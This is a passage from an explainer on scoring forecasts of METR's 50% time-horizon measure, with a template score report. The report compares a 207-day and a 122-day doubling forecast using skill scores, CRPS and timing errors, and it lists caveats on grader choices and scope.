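A forecast's good score on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to other work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work is much messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the task length at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is a different quantity at a different success rate, so it needs a separate forecast and grade.

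### The score report

A grader can copy this form and replace the entries.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's 50% time horizon, record-holding public models |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 table, before the March 2026 correction |
| Start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025, 60 minutes |
| Outcomes | o3, 121 minutes; GPT-5, 214; Claude Opus 4.5, 320 |
| Scale | Doublings since the start; squared errors for skill |
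| References | "No change" and the 207-day trend |
| Assumed spread | Normal distribution, standard deviation of one doubling |

| Score | 207-day forecast | 122-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against "no change" | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Skill against the 207-day trend | 0 | 0.78 |
| Mean size error | −0.97 doublings | −0.42 doublings |
| Size error at the last date | −1.10 doublings | −0.18 doublings |
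| Timing error at the last date (the same miss in days) | −227 days | −22 days |
| CRPS, average of three models | 0.59 doublings | 0.31 doublings |
| Correlation in doublings | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Caveats:

- The grader chose the starting model and the 122-day rival after the outcomes were known. Starting from o3 cuts the rival's skill against the 207-day trend to 0.01.
- The three outcomes share one set of tasks and are not independent.
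- METR's interval for the last outcome is wider than the gap between the forecasts.
- The grader supplied the probability distributions.
- The scores apply to METR's software tasks, and not to AI research or office work in general.
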